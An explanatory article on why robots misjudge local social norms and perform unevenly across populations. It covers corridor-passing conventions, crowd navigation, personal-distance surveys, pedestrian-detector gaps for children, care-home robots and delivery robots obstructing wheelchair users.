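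Police and fire services need practical arrangements before the first ride. Judging by the blackout, these should include a telephone number that somebody answers, a way for crews to move a stalled car, and an agreed point at which the company stops the service. Koopman told Reuters that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. Rules like these would cost companies money, since the extra staff would have little to do on ordinary days, but without them much of the burden in an emergency falls on the city's crews.

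Residents may still object to a service that has every permit. Uber and Lyft drivers protested outside the San Francisco hearing, largely because they feared for their jobs, and a better safety record would not ease that fear. The National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo's opening in Houston because it lets blind people travel there more independently. A crash rate averages over everyone on the road, so it can't show whether the people who benefit from the taxis are also the ones who put up with the blocked streets.

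New York City and London have different powers over driverless taxis. When Waymo was testing in New York City in November 2025, state law required drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel, so the city could not allow driverless taxis unless the state changed the law. Waymo plans to begin its European service in London and Munich. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government issue a permit for a driverless taxi service only with the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult the emergency services that the taxis are likely to affect. London can therefore set conditions before service begins, rather than having to ask for them after its streets have jammed, as San Francisco did.

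## Why do robots misjudge local norms and social expectations?

Robots misjudge local norms mainly because people seldom state them. A recording shows what people did, but usually not what they avoided doing or what would have annoyed them. A robot can learn a simple custom, such as which side to pass on, from a few encounters, but most norms require far more evidence. There is little proof so far that adapting a robot to a national culture works better than letting it adapt to the person it is with.

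### Why a norm is harder to learn than a room

A social norm is a shared, often unwritten expectation about how to behave in a situation. People judge one another by how well they meet these expectations (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021, *Making Appearances*).

A robot can map a room with a laser sensor, but it can't measure a social norm the same way. Suppose its camera records a waiting room where everybody leaves the chair by the door empty. People may be keeping it free for an elderly patient, or they may be avoiding a draught. The recordings would look the same, but it would be rude for the robot to block the chair only in the first case.

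The same behaviour can be fine in one place and odd in another. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey in which 555 Americans rated everyday behaviour from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading scored 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown pavement.

Who else is present also matters. In *Robot Etiquette*, Karreman, Utama and colleagues (2014) had a robot approach people working in pairs. People generally liked it to come from the front and disliked it coming from behind, but their partner's presence changed how they responded.

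Norms differ between societies and change over time. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Compared with data from 20 years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A robot's model of good manners can therefore become outdated even if the robot stays in the same place.

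### Learning which side to pass on

A convention is a norm people follow because others do, even though another rule would have worked as well. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian meet in a narrow corridor. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass smoothly. Otherwise they block each other. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In the table, 1 means they pass smoothly and 0 means they block each other.

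| | Pedestrian keeps right | Pedestrian keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps right | 1 | 0 |
| Robot keeps left | 0 | 1 |

The table shows no advantage to keeping right over keeping left. But once everybody keeps right, nobody gains by switching alone, so the custom persists. If a share *p* of people keep right, a robot that always keeps right succeeds with probability *p*, and one that always keeps left with probability 1 − *p*.

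In a town where 90% of people keep right, a robot that always keeps right passes people smoothly 90% of the time, but in a town where 90% keep left, it does so only 10% of the time. This generalisation gap of 80 percentage points exists even if the corridors are identical.

The robot can close most of this gap by watching pedestrians. Suppose it starts by assigning a 95% probability to the town keeping right, so the odds that the town keeps left are 1 to 19. If 90% of pedestrians keep left in a left-keeping town and 10% do in a right-keeping one, each pedestrian the robot sees keeping left multiplies those odds by nine. After two, the odds are 81 to 19, which is an 81% probability that the town keeps left.

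| Leftward passes in a row | Probability that the town keeps left | Chance that the next person keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |

The robot should switch sides if the first two people it passes both keep left, because the next person is then more likely than not to keep left too. This rule would rarely mislead it in a right-keeping town, where the first two people both keep left only 1% of the time.

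This calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of town and that people's choices don't depend on the robot. If the robot stays close to one wall and pedestrians step around it, it learns little about the local custom from their movements. A railway station may also have a different custom from the street outside.

### Why most norms take longer to learn

The norms for passing in a corridor are unusually easy to learn because people pass each other often and both can tell at once when it goes wrong. Many other norms concern things people rarely do. Suppose a robot has to work out whether it is rude to walk between two people who are talking. Perhaps 5% of passers-by would do so if nobody minded, compared with perhaps 0.5% if it were rude.

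The robot starts with a 50% probability that the short cut is rude and watches 20 people, all of whom walk around the pair. The chance of seeing this is 90% if the short cut is rude and 36% if it isn't, so the probability that it is rude rises only to 72%. Reaching 95% would take about 64 passers-by, none of whom cut through, and the robot would still have learned about only one norm in one kind of place.

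People often don't tell a robot when it has offended them. Someone who finds it rude may just walk away, and the robot may record the encounter as a success. If each offended person has a 5% chance of complaining, a robot that offends 20 people has a 36% chance of receiving no complaints.

Trial and error, which helped π0.5 learn to grasp objects, is also a poor way to learn manners. A robot can find out how slippery a mug is by dropping it on a cushion a few times, but it can't find out whether people mind a tap on the shoulder without tapping some who may mind.

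A robot could ask people about local norms. This works well in a home, where a family can explain once that the blue sponge is only for the sink, but badly on a pavement, where most encounters last a few seconds and the question itself would be a nuisance.

### The freezing robot problem

In a crowded corridor, people make room by turning a shoulder or shortening a step, and they rely on others to do the same. If a robot's planning program ignores this cooperation, it may rate every path forward as unsafe once the crowd becomes complicated enough, and the robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Yet a workable path usually exists, as Trautman (2013) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

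Suppose a robot needs a gap of 80 cm, and two people are walking towards it 60 cm apart. If its program treats them as moving obstacles, the robot can't fit between them. But if each person steps 10 cm aside, as people commonly do, the gap becomes 80 cm.

Uncertainty can make freezing worse. A program might predict a person's position to within 10 cm half a second ahead but only to within a metre three seconds ahead. If it treats everywhere the person might be as blocked, a few pedestrians can close off a wide hall. But Trautman and Krause concluded that freezing has little to do with how accurate the predictions are. In the example with the 60 cm gap, the program could predict both walkers perfectly and still find no room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that the program needs a model of how people and robots avoid collisions together.

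One way to build such a model is to predict everybody's paths jointly:

p(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ ∏ p(xᵢ) × ∏ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here x₀ is the robot's path, and x₁ to xₙ are the paths of the *n* people around it. Each p(xᵢ) is the probability of a path if nobody else were there. The second product covers every pair of paths, and ψ is near 0 if the two come too close and near 1 if they don't. In the example, the most natural path for both walkers is straight ahead, but with the robot between them ψ would be near 0. If each walker steps a little aside, their paths are slightly less natural but ψ rises to nearly 1, so this combination of paths is more probable. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination.

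How readily people make way is a local norm. Visitors in a quiet museum may step well aside, while commuters running for a train may not. A robot freezes if its program underestimates how much people will cooperate, and forces them out of its path if the program overestimates it.

*Frozone* (2020) presents a program that tries to avoid these situations by working out where the robot would be likely to freeze and get in people's way, then steering it around that area. The robot froze less often than with existing methods, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

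### Personal distance in 42 countries

The anthropologist Edward Hall argued in 1966 that culture is the main influence on how close people stand to each other. He described southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries as "contact" cultures, where people stand closer and touch more than in North America, northern Europe and Asia.

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) compared how much distance 8,943 people in 42 countries prefer to keep from others. Participants saw a drawing of two figures at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. They imagined being one figure and marked how close the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. The average distance was 135.1 cm for a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for someone they were close to.

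Average preferred distances differed clearly between countries, but a designer could not capture those differences with a single setting for each country. A country's preferred distance from strangers correlated only modestly (0.38) with its preferred distance from close friends and partners. Romanians wanted the most space from strangers but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). The Romanian sample had only 56 people, 48 of them women, so Romania's place at the top of the ranking is uncertain.

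People in warmer countries preferred to be closer to strangers but further from friends and others they knew well. Where the average annual temperature was 20 degrees higher, the preferred distance was about 16 cm shorter for strangers and 25 cm longer for people they knew well. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as keeping warm in cold countries, but their survey can't establish the cause. It also recorded only people's stated preferences, and they may behave differently in a real conversation.

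### How a robot should approach a group

People may not want robots to keep the same distances as humans do. Joosse and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group of People*, an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Participants judged the appropriateness of different ways a robot could approach a small group. They generally preferred it to stay out of people's intimate space, which extends to about 46 cm in Hall's scheme.

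Chinese participants found closer approaches by a robot more appropriate than Americans did, and the Argentinians' ratings were more like the Americans'. Under Hall's division, Argentinians should have accepted the closest approaches. The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries* reports that Argentina was also at the close end of the 42 countries in the study of distances between people. A designer who used data about people to set a robot's distance in Buenos Aires might therefore bring it too close.

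The evidence for this is limited, because the survey had only about 60 participants per country and none of them met a robot. A robot joining a group also differs from a conversation between two people. Still, the result fits the later argument in *Making Appearances* that human norms for approaching people won't transfer exactly to robots, because robots' bodies differ from ours.

The people who supply a robot's training data have their own habits too. If operators in one country steer a robot through crowds by remote control, a policy that copies them will also copy how far they keep the robot from people.

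### A care-home robot adapted to its users' cultures

The most direct test of cultural adaptation was *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021), held in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Residents used Pepper, a talking humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. It could chat, play music and games, show videos and help residents call their families.

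Some residents had a culturally adapted version of the robot. Before the first meeting, the researchers loaded it with information about English, Indian or Japanese culture, whichever the resident identified with. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football. If a resident turned out to like sumo wrestling, the robot also raised its estimate of how likely they were to enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

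Other residents had a less adapted version of the robot, which used a smaller, general set of information and guessed. For example, it might bow to an English resident and ask about Bollywood films. Both versions stored what the resident told them and became more personal in the second week. A third group had no robot.

| | Adapted robot | Less adapted robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 12 | 11 | 10 |
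| Emotional wellbeing before (0–100) | 83.0 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Emotional wellbeing after | 89.3 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Perceived cultural competence after one week (0–28) | 20.83 | 19.45 | – |
| Perceived cultural competence after two weeks | 22.42 | 21.27 | – |

Emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the adapted robot than with no robot (p = 0.019). But most of that difference came from a 15-point fall in the group without a robot, while the group with the adapted robot rose by only 6 points. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. This was also the only significant result among the 12 measures on which the trial compared the two groups. If the measures were independent and the robot had no effect, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

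Comparing the two robots is a better test of cultural adaptation, since both groups had company and something new to do. Residents rated the adapted robot's cultural competence only about one point higher out of 28, and the researchers report no significant difference. The article's text says the adapted robot had a nearly significant advantage over the less adapted one for overall mental health (p = 0.065), but a table gives the same figures for the comparison with no robot, so it is unclear which is right.

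Between the first and second weeks, the ratings of both robots rose by more than the gap between the two robots. Learning about the individual may therefore matter at least as much as starting with the right culture, although residents were also getting used to the robot. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because it had 23 people in the two robot groups, included only three Japanese participants overall, and tested the robots for two weeks.

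### Do national averages hide larger differences within a country?

One objection is that people in one country differ so much that a national average is useless to a robot. The care-home trial gives this some support. It recruited 15 residents who identified with English culture and 15 who identified with Indian culture, mostly or entirely from homes in England. The mix was deliberate, but a robot that relied on its location would have used the wrong cultural information for half of them.

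The American survey of everyday behaviour also suggests wide disagreement. Each situation received about 40 ratings, and the typical uncertainty in the average was 0.32 points. This implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40) on a scale with only 10 steps. However, Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people in the same society generally agree about what is appropriate. Both findings can be true if most people agree that shouting in church is worse than shouting at a football game but differ over how bad it is.

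Age and sex explain little of the variation in preferred distance. Women wanted only about 4 cm more space from strangers than men did, and a 70-year-old wanted about 4 cm more from an acquaintance than a 20-year-old did. A designer would gain little by replacing a robot's national distance setting with one for each age group.

The usefulness of a national average depends on how much people differ within countries compared with between them. Suppose national averages have a standard deviation of 15 cm, and individuals within each country have one of 30 cm. Knowing someone's country then reduces the robot's typical error only from about 34 cm to 30 cm, so the objection is strong in this case.

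The average may also be the wrong target. Sorokowska and colleagues asked people for the closest distance they found comfortable, so a robot that stops at the average will be too close for about half the people it meets. If the average is 135 cm and the standard deviation is 30 cm, the robot would have to stop about 173 cm away so that only 10% of people found it too close. At that distance, some people might have trouble hearing the robot.

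For conventions, though, a robot does need to know what most people do. If 90% of a town keeps left, the robot should too, just as a car should drive on the same side of the road as other cars. Averages also make reasonable first guesses on a pavement, where a robot has no time to learn about individuals. In a home, it can start from the same guess and then ask what people there prefer.

### Can AI models predict what people find appropriate?

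General-purpose AI models are trained on a great deal of text about manners, so a robot that uses one might not need to learn every norm by watching people. Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for each of the 555 situations in the American survey, such as laughing at a job interview. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. Among three later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

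The models had an easier task in one respect, because they estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions, which differ from it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think their society expects. Even so, GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation between situations, which is impressive regardless of how the participants did.

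GPT-4.5 made some strange mistakes. It predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, when the actual rating was 6.43, and 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, when the actual rating was 7.72. The models' errors were also correlated, so a robot that checked one model's answer against others would often get the same wrong answer. The survey covered only the United States and described each situation in words, whereas a robot has to recognise the situation first.

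### Judging a crowd from a robot's camera

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models on scenes from a robot's camera. They wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 short clips of robots that people had steered through crowds on a university campus. Some questions were about where people were and how they moved, and others were about social interactions, such as whether a pedestrian and the robot were affecting each other's paths. At least five people answered the questions for each clip.

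The score is the average share of people who gave the same answer as the model:

A = (1/N) Σ (people who gave the model's answer / people who answered)

Each answer scores the share of people who chose it. If three out of five people think a pedestrian is giving way, "yes" scores 0.6 and "no" scores 0.4. A model can score 1 only if everybody agrees on every question. Giving the most common answer to each question scored 0.74, the highest possible result.

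| | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Simple hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini (best model) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The best model agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, yet it did worse than simple rules. The rules used the pedestrians' positions directly, which suggests that much of the models' difficulty was in working out where people were. Models answered the social questions better when the researchers helped them with the questions about position and movement.

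These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test can't show whether a model judges a scene as local people do, because all the clips came from one campus and the researchers recruited their participants online.

In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people chose the path they would take through scenes from the same collection of recordings. The researchers asked a model to choose 12 times for each scene, and its two most frequent choices included the people's favourite in most scenes. This is weaker evidence than it seems because each scene had only three or four paths, so two picked at random would include the favourite half to two-thirds of the time. The participants also chose according to how they walk, which may not be how they want a robot to move.

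### Norms from other cultures

Models are more reliable for some cultures than for others. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reviews several earlier tests. In one, the now outdated GPT-4V answered between 43% and 72% of questions about pictures correctly, depending on which of 11 countries they came from. In another, models did worse in local languages than in English, even when the questions were about local culture. This language gap matters for robots that take instructions from the people around them.

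Most of these tests check whether a model can recognise things such as clothing or a ritual. *NormViz* (2026) comes closer to what a robot needs by testing whether a model can tell if the behaviour in a picture is expected, avoided or neither in a given culture. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored 58 to 67 at recognising expected behaviour but only 14 to 54 at recognising behaviour to avoid.

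A robot may recognise a polite bow but miss an insult, which is more useful to recognise. One likely reason is that people rarely do, photograph or describe what their culture avoids, so models have few examples to learn from. Better image recognition would solve only part of this, because the models studied often lacked the cultural knowledge to judge a behaviour however it was presented.

### How researchers score social navigation

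Most tests of how robots move among people would not detect rude behaviour. According to the review *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), standard evaluations in two leading simulators focus on whether the robot finishes its task, whether it collides with anybody and what distance it keeps. A robot that drove past a queue for a lift, stayed a metre from everybody and went in first would do well on all these measures, and would score better on speed than a robot that waited its turn.

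Some newer measures address this. One assesses whether a robot leaves people free to act as they want, which could reveal when it gets through a crowd only by making everyone else move. The review also describes the Social Navigation Protocol as one of the few real-world tests in which people rate whether the robot met their expectations.

Norms are hard to learn when people don't say that a robot bothers them, and asking them directly partly solves this problem. If a robot annoys 10% of the people it passes, interviews with 100 of them would typically give an estimate between about 4% and 16%, even if nobody had complained. But a company would have to repeat the interviews in each new place, and it would still miss anyone who had started taking another route to avoid the robot.

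## Why can a robot work well for one population and badly for another?

A robot can have a low error rate overall and still fail often with a particular group, such as children or wheelchair users. Sometimes its software recognises that group less reliably. In other cases the robot behaves the same way with everyone, but what is a minor nuisance to one person is a serious obstacle to another.

Suppose a car's camera software finds 98% of adults and 80% of children. On a street where children make up 5% of pedestrians, it finds 97.1% of everybody (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80%). Outside a school, where they make up half, it finds 89%. The software hasn't changed, only the mix of people. In general, the overall rate is

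A = Σ w_g a_g

where w_g is group g's share of the population and a_g is the success rate for that group.

The formula also shows why a developer might neglect a small group. On the first street, raising the rate for children from 80% to 98% would raise the overall rate by 0.9 points. Raising the rate for adults from 98% to 99% would raise it by 0.95 points, so a team judged on the average would gain slightly more by improving the rate for adults.

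### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors, programs that draw a box around each person in an image. Four detect many kinds of object and four are designed for pedestrians. The researchers used 8,311 street images from four public collections, leaving out people who were mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. They labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and one collection already had skin-tone labels.

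The study has been revised since 2023. The table gives results from the latest version, averaged over the eight detectors. The miss rate is the share of labelled people that a detector failed to find.

| Group | People labelled | Average miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75 |
| Children | 591 | 43.89 |
| Men and boys | 8,805 | 20.32 |
| Women and girls | 7,265 | 21.52 |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.15 |
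| Darker skin | 789 | 29.71 |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. But the miss rate for everyone with an age label was about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults, because children were only 3% of the sample.

The best detectors did not have the smallest gaps in miss rates between adults and children. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a gap of 21.4 points. CSP had a smaller gap of 12.7 points but missed more of both groups (37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children).

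Li and colleagues suspect that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in the image, and the people the detectors missed did tend to be small. If size is the main cause, the detectors should also miss distant adults, and adding pictures of children to the training data would help only partly. Comparing children with adults who appear equally small would show how much of the difference in detection is due to size.

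The researchers also repeated the test with fewer adults, and the age gap hardly changed. The formula predicts this, since the mix of people in a test doesn't affect the rate for each group. The result doesn't show whether a detector trained on more children would do better.

### Darkness and rain

By day, the detectors missed men and women equally often, at about 17%. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. The gap in miss rates between children and adults was more than 22 percentage points by day and grew at night.

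In rain, the average miss rate rose from 17.9% to 29.1% for adults and from 39.2% to 50.6% for children, so the age gap stayed at about 21 points. Yet the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four specialised detectors, probably because the rainy images contained very few children. Every detector's miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20. PRNet's gap was slightly wider in the rain. A finding of "no significant bias" can therefore result simply from testing too few people from the group.

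### A result that changed

The 2023 preprint, then titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 points more often than lighter-skinned people, and that the gap widened at night. In the latest version, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people 0.44 points more often on average, and three of the general detectors missed them significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. The age gap barely changed between versions, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

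*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also found little difference by skin tone. In two collections of photographs, a newer detector, YOLO11, found about 82% to 83% of people across gender and ethnic groups. It did slightly better with darker skin than with lighter skin. But these were general photographs, and results may differ on a dark street. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence that detectors miss children is much stronger than the evidence of a general gap by skin tone.

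Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture instead, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tested more often missed people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight or who were side-on to the camera. The last result is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on. Hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or shoulders. The study had no separate category for wheelchair users, who sit lower and whose legs look different from a walking person's.

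These tests didn't measure how often a car would hit anybody. They used research detectors on single images, whereas a driverless car usually combines several sensors and monitors the road continuously. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images and the misses were independent, it would miss the child in five images in a row only 1.6% of the time. But the misses aren't independent, because a child who is small and far away in one image is still so in the next. Waymo's crash rates don't show whether some groups are hit more often either, because they average over everybody.

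A car also has to decide whether to yield to a pedestrian it has detected. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, a September 2026 benchmark paper, concerns cars that use language models to make that decision. Its title indicates that these cars can inherit human drivers' biases, so a car could detect two pedestrians equally well and still be more likely to yield to one of them.

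### The wheelchair that moved backwards

Jutta Treviranus directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (2017), Treviranus describes a friend who travels backwards in a wheelchair, pushing with his feet and looking over his shoulder. He moves faster than most pedestrians, and his path can seem erratic. Treviranus calls the friend Adam in this article, but later versions of the story are about a woman.

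Treviranus showed recordings of her friend to models designed to guide driverless cars. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the American disability-rights organisation DREDF, describes what appears to be the same test. The model failed to recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the junction, which would have caused a collision.

According to Treviranus, the developers expected the models to improve after training on more examples of wheelchair users. When she tested them again, they chose to drive on with greater confidence. Funktionsrätt Sverige's *Artificial intelligence that does not discriminate* (2019), the slides for a talk she gave in Sweden, includes the heading "Smarter is not always better".

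More data could make a model more confident in a wrong prediction. Suppose a model uses the direction a wheelchair faces as a shortcut for predicting where it is going. If all *n* wheelchairs it has seen moved forwards, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after 10 examples and 99.9% after 1,000. When somebody facing away from the road rolls backwards into it, the model with 1,000 examples is more certain than the model with 10 that they are leaving the road.

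DREDF describes such evidence as anecdotal, and the story is at least seven years old. It shows how a car could fail, but not how often current cars would. It also shows that results reported by group can hide failures, because each group's result is an average too. A detector could score well on "wheelchair users" and still fail with the few who travel backwards.

### Robots that mishear some speakers

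Spoken instructions cause a similar problem when a robot's speech recognition has learned mostly from other kinds of voices. The usual measure is the word error rate:

W = (S + D + I) / N

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and her colleagues at Stanford tested speech recognition systems from five large technology companies on interviews with Americans. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The average rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers.

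If each word has the same chance of being wrong, a system with a 19% error rate gets every word of a five-word instruction right 35% of the time. A system with a 35% error rate does so 12% of the time. Newer systems make far fewer errors than the ones in that study, but unequal error rates still matter when both are low. A robot would get the whole instruction right 90% of the time with a 2% error rate and 82% of the time with a 4% error rate.

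The interviews also differed from conversations with a household robot, which may be several metres from the speaker with its own motors running. Children have higher voices and less consistent pronunciation than adults, and some older people speak softly or slowly. A good score for adults speaking into a nearby microphone is therefore weak evidence that a robot will understand a five-year-old or a grandmother across the kitchen.

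### Who looks after the care robot?

A nursing home robot affects the residents it is meant to help and the staff who have to run it. The anthropologist James Wright studied both groups for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, he explains that Japan's government and robotics industry were trying to automate a wide range of care tasks.

Wright followed trials of three robots at one publicly funded home: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal meant to comfort them; and Pepper, the humanoid that the CARESSES trial also used. The robots were supposed to save staff time, but the home's director decided that none saved enough. Wright reports that staff had to wheel Hug from room to room, watch residents who were using Paro, and join in Pepper's sessions to get residents to take part.

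*Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of the book, concludes that the robots increased the staff's workload because "robots demand care too". The robots also disrupted the parts of the job that staff found most meaningful, and the home eventually returned them.

A robot can do its task well and still slow down the people who use it. Suppose a lifting robot saves a care worker three minutes per lift but takes four minutes to fetch and set up, so each use adds a minute to the work. In another home, where the rooms are close together and fetching and setting up the robot takes one minute, the same robot would save two minutes.

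By contrast, Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* summarises a study of Japanese nursing homes that found the benefits named in the title. But many of the "robots" in such homes are unlike the ones Wright observed. According to Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?*, almost three-quarters of Japan's nursing homes used at least one care robot in 2022. The most popular kind was monitoring equipment, such as bed pads and sensors that alert staff when a resident may be about to fall.

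A sensor under a mattress stays where it is and needs attention mainly when it raises an alarm. Quite plausibly, such devices save work while a robot that staff must push, charge and supervise creates it. Both kinds of evidence have limits. Wright studied one home closely, and its problems may not be typical. Comparisons across many homes can reveal wider effects, but researchers must separate the robots' effects from other differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't.

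### Delivery robots on the pavement

In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a road when a delivery robot stopped on the dropped kerb she needed. Somebody on foot could have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot, but she couldn't. The university paused its trial of the Starship Technologies robots.

A narrow pavement causes the same difficulty. A robot 60 cm wide that stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide leaves 45 cm on each side. Most adults can turn sideways and get past, but a wheelchair about 65 cm wide can't, and the kerb may prevent its user from going around by the road. Suppose wheelchair users are 1% of the people a robot passes, and it blocks one in ten of them but nobody else. Its average performance then looks excellent, because it blocks only 0.1% of passers-by.

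By 2026, complaints about these robots had become common in some cities. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, describes broken-down robots causing obstructions and a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) covers an injury in New Jersey and concerns about wheelchair access. Two robots from different companies smashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago in late March, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions*.

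The companies say such accidents are occasional and safety is a priority. Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, which ran the two robots in Chicago, paid for the damaged shelters. Starship told MyJoyOnline that its robots are perfectly safe and that people need time to get used to them. In Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, a Serve representative points out that nobody has to order a delivery by robot. But a wheelchair user who meets the robot on the pavement may never have ordered a delivery.

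Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, and the official who manages the city's programme says complaints are infrequent (Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*). This may mean that the robots cause little trouble there, but the number of complaints doesn't measure how often the robots block the few people who can't step aside.

Camron Bridgford, who worked on a 2021 trial in four American cities, told Next City that the biggest barriers were missing pavements, poor kerb ramps and a lack of maintenance. She may well be right, since a broken pavement is there all day. But where the pavement is already bad, a robot takes up the most useful space. A robot that works well in a district with wide, smooth pavements can therefore be a hazard a few streets away.

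### City rules to 2026

According to McClure, more than 20 American states classify delivery robots as pedestrians. This lets the robots use the pavement, but people can't ask a robot that is in the way to move, as they usually can with a pedestrian.

City rules vary widely. Toronto has banned the robots from its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco limits them to less busy areas. Glendale was considering a temporary ban in June 2026. Its councillors said the robots had appeared without warning, and Kassakhian wants rules on insurance, accessibility and busy areas.

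In 2022, Chicago approved a pilot programme that runs until May 2027. By June 2026, about 4,400 people had signed a petition to suspend it until the city did safety tests and set clear rules, and two small areas had banned the robots. When alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed residents of his ward about an expansion, nearly 83% of roughly 500 respondents strongly disagreed with it. He blocked the expansion but let Coco stay in the part of the ward it already served. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a survey, so actual opposition may be lower. The reported total also doesn't separate people the robots had obstructed from people who simply disliked them.

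### Do the remedies work?

Reporting results by group is the easiest remedy, but it requires enough people in each group. To estimate a miss rate near 44% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 380 children. One dataset that Li and colleagues used, recorded at night, had only 68 labelled children, which gives a margin of about 12 points. A company that records an ordinary street will film enough adults long before it films enough children or wheelchair users, so it has to seek out those groups.

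Once separate results show a developer where the problem is, the next step is usually to add training data from the missing group. In the posture tests, Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a version of Cascade R-CNN that had been trained on large, varied datasets before specialising in pedestrians. It had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps between postures. At one setting, hiding the left knee raised its miss rate by about 7 points, compared with 28 for another detector, ALFNet. This suggests that broader training helps, though the two detectors also differ in design.

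A better test would be to train the same detector with and without the extra people. Li and colleagues suggest adding training images of underrepresented groups in poor light, but they tested only existing detectors. The closest evidence is from Xing and colleagues, who stopped a robot arm from relying on a shortcut by adding demonstrations from both camera positions. By the same reasoning, a few recordings of people travelling backwards might help a driverless car more than thousands of ordinary wheelchair recordings.

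Participatory design goes further by involving the people affected in deciding what to build. In *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), one of the researchers, who used a powered wheelchair, helped work out how driverless cars could communicate with wheelchair users who want to cross the road. A study like this can uncover needs that other designers would miss, but one such participant is too few to measure whether crossing becomes safer or easier.

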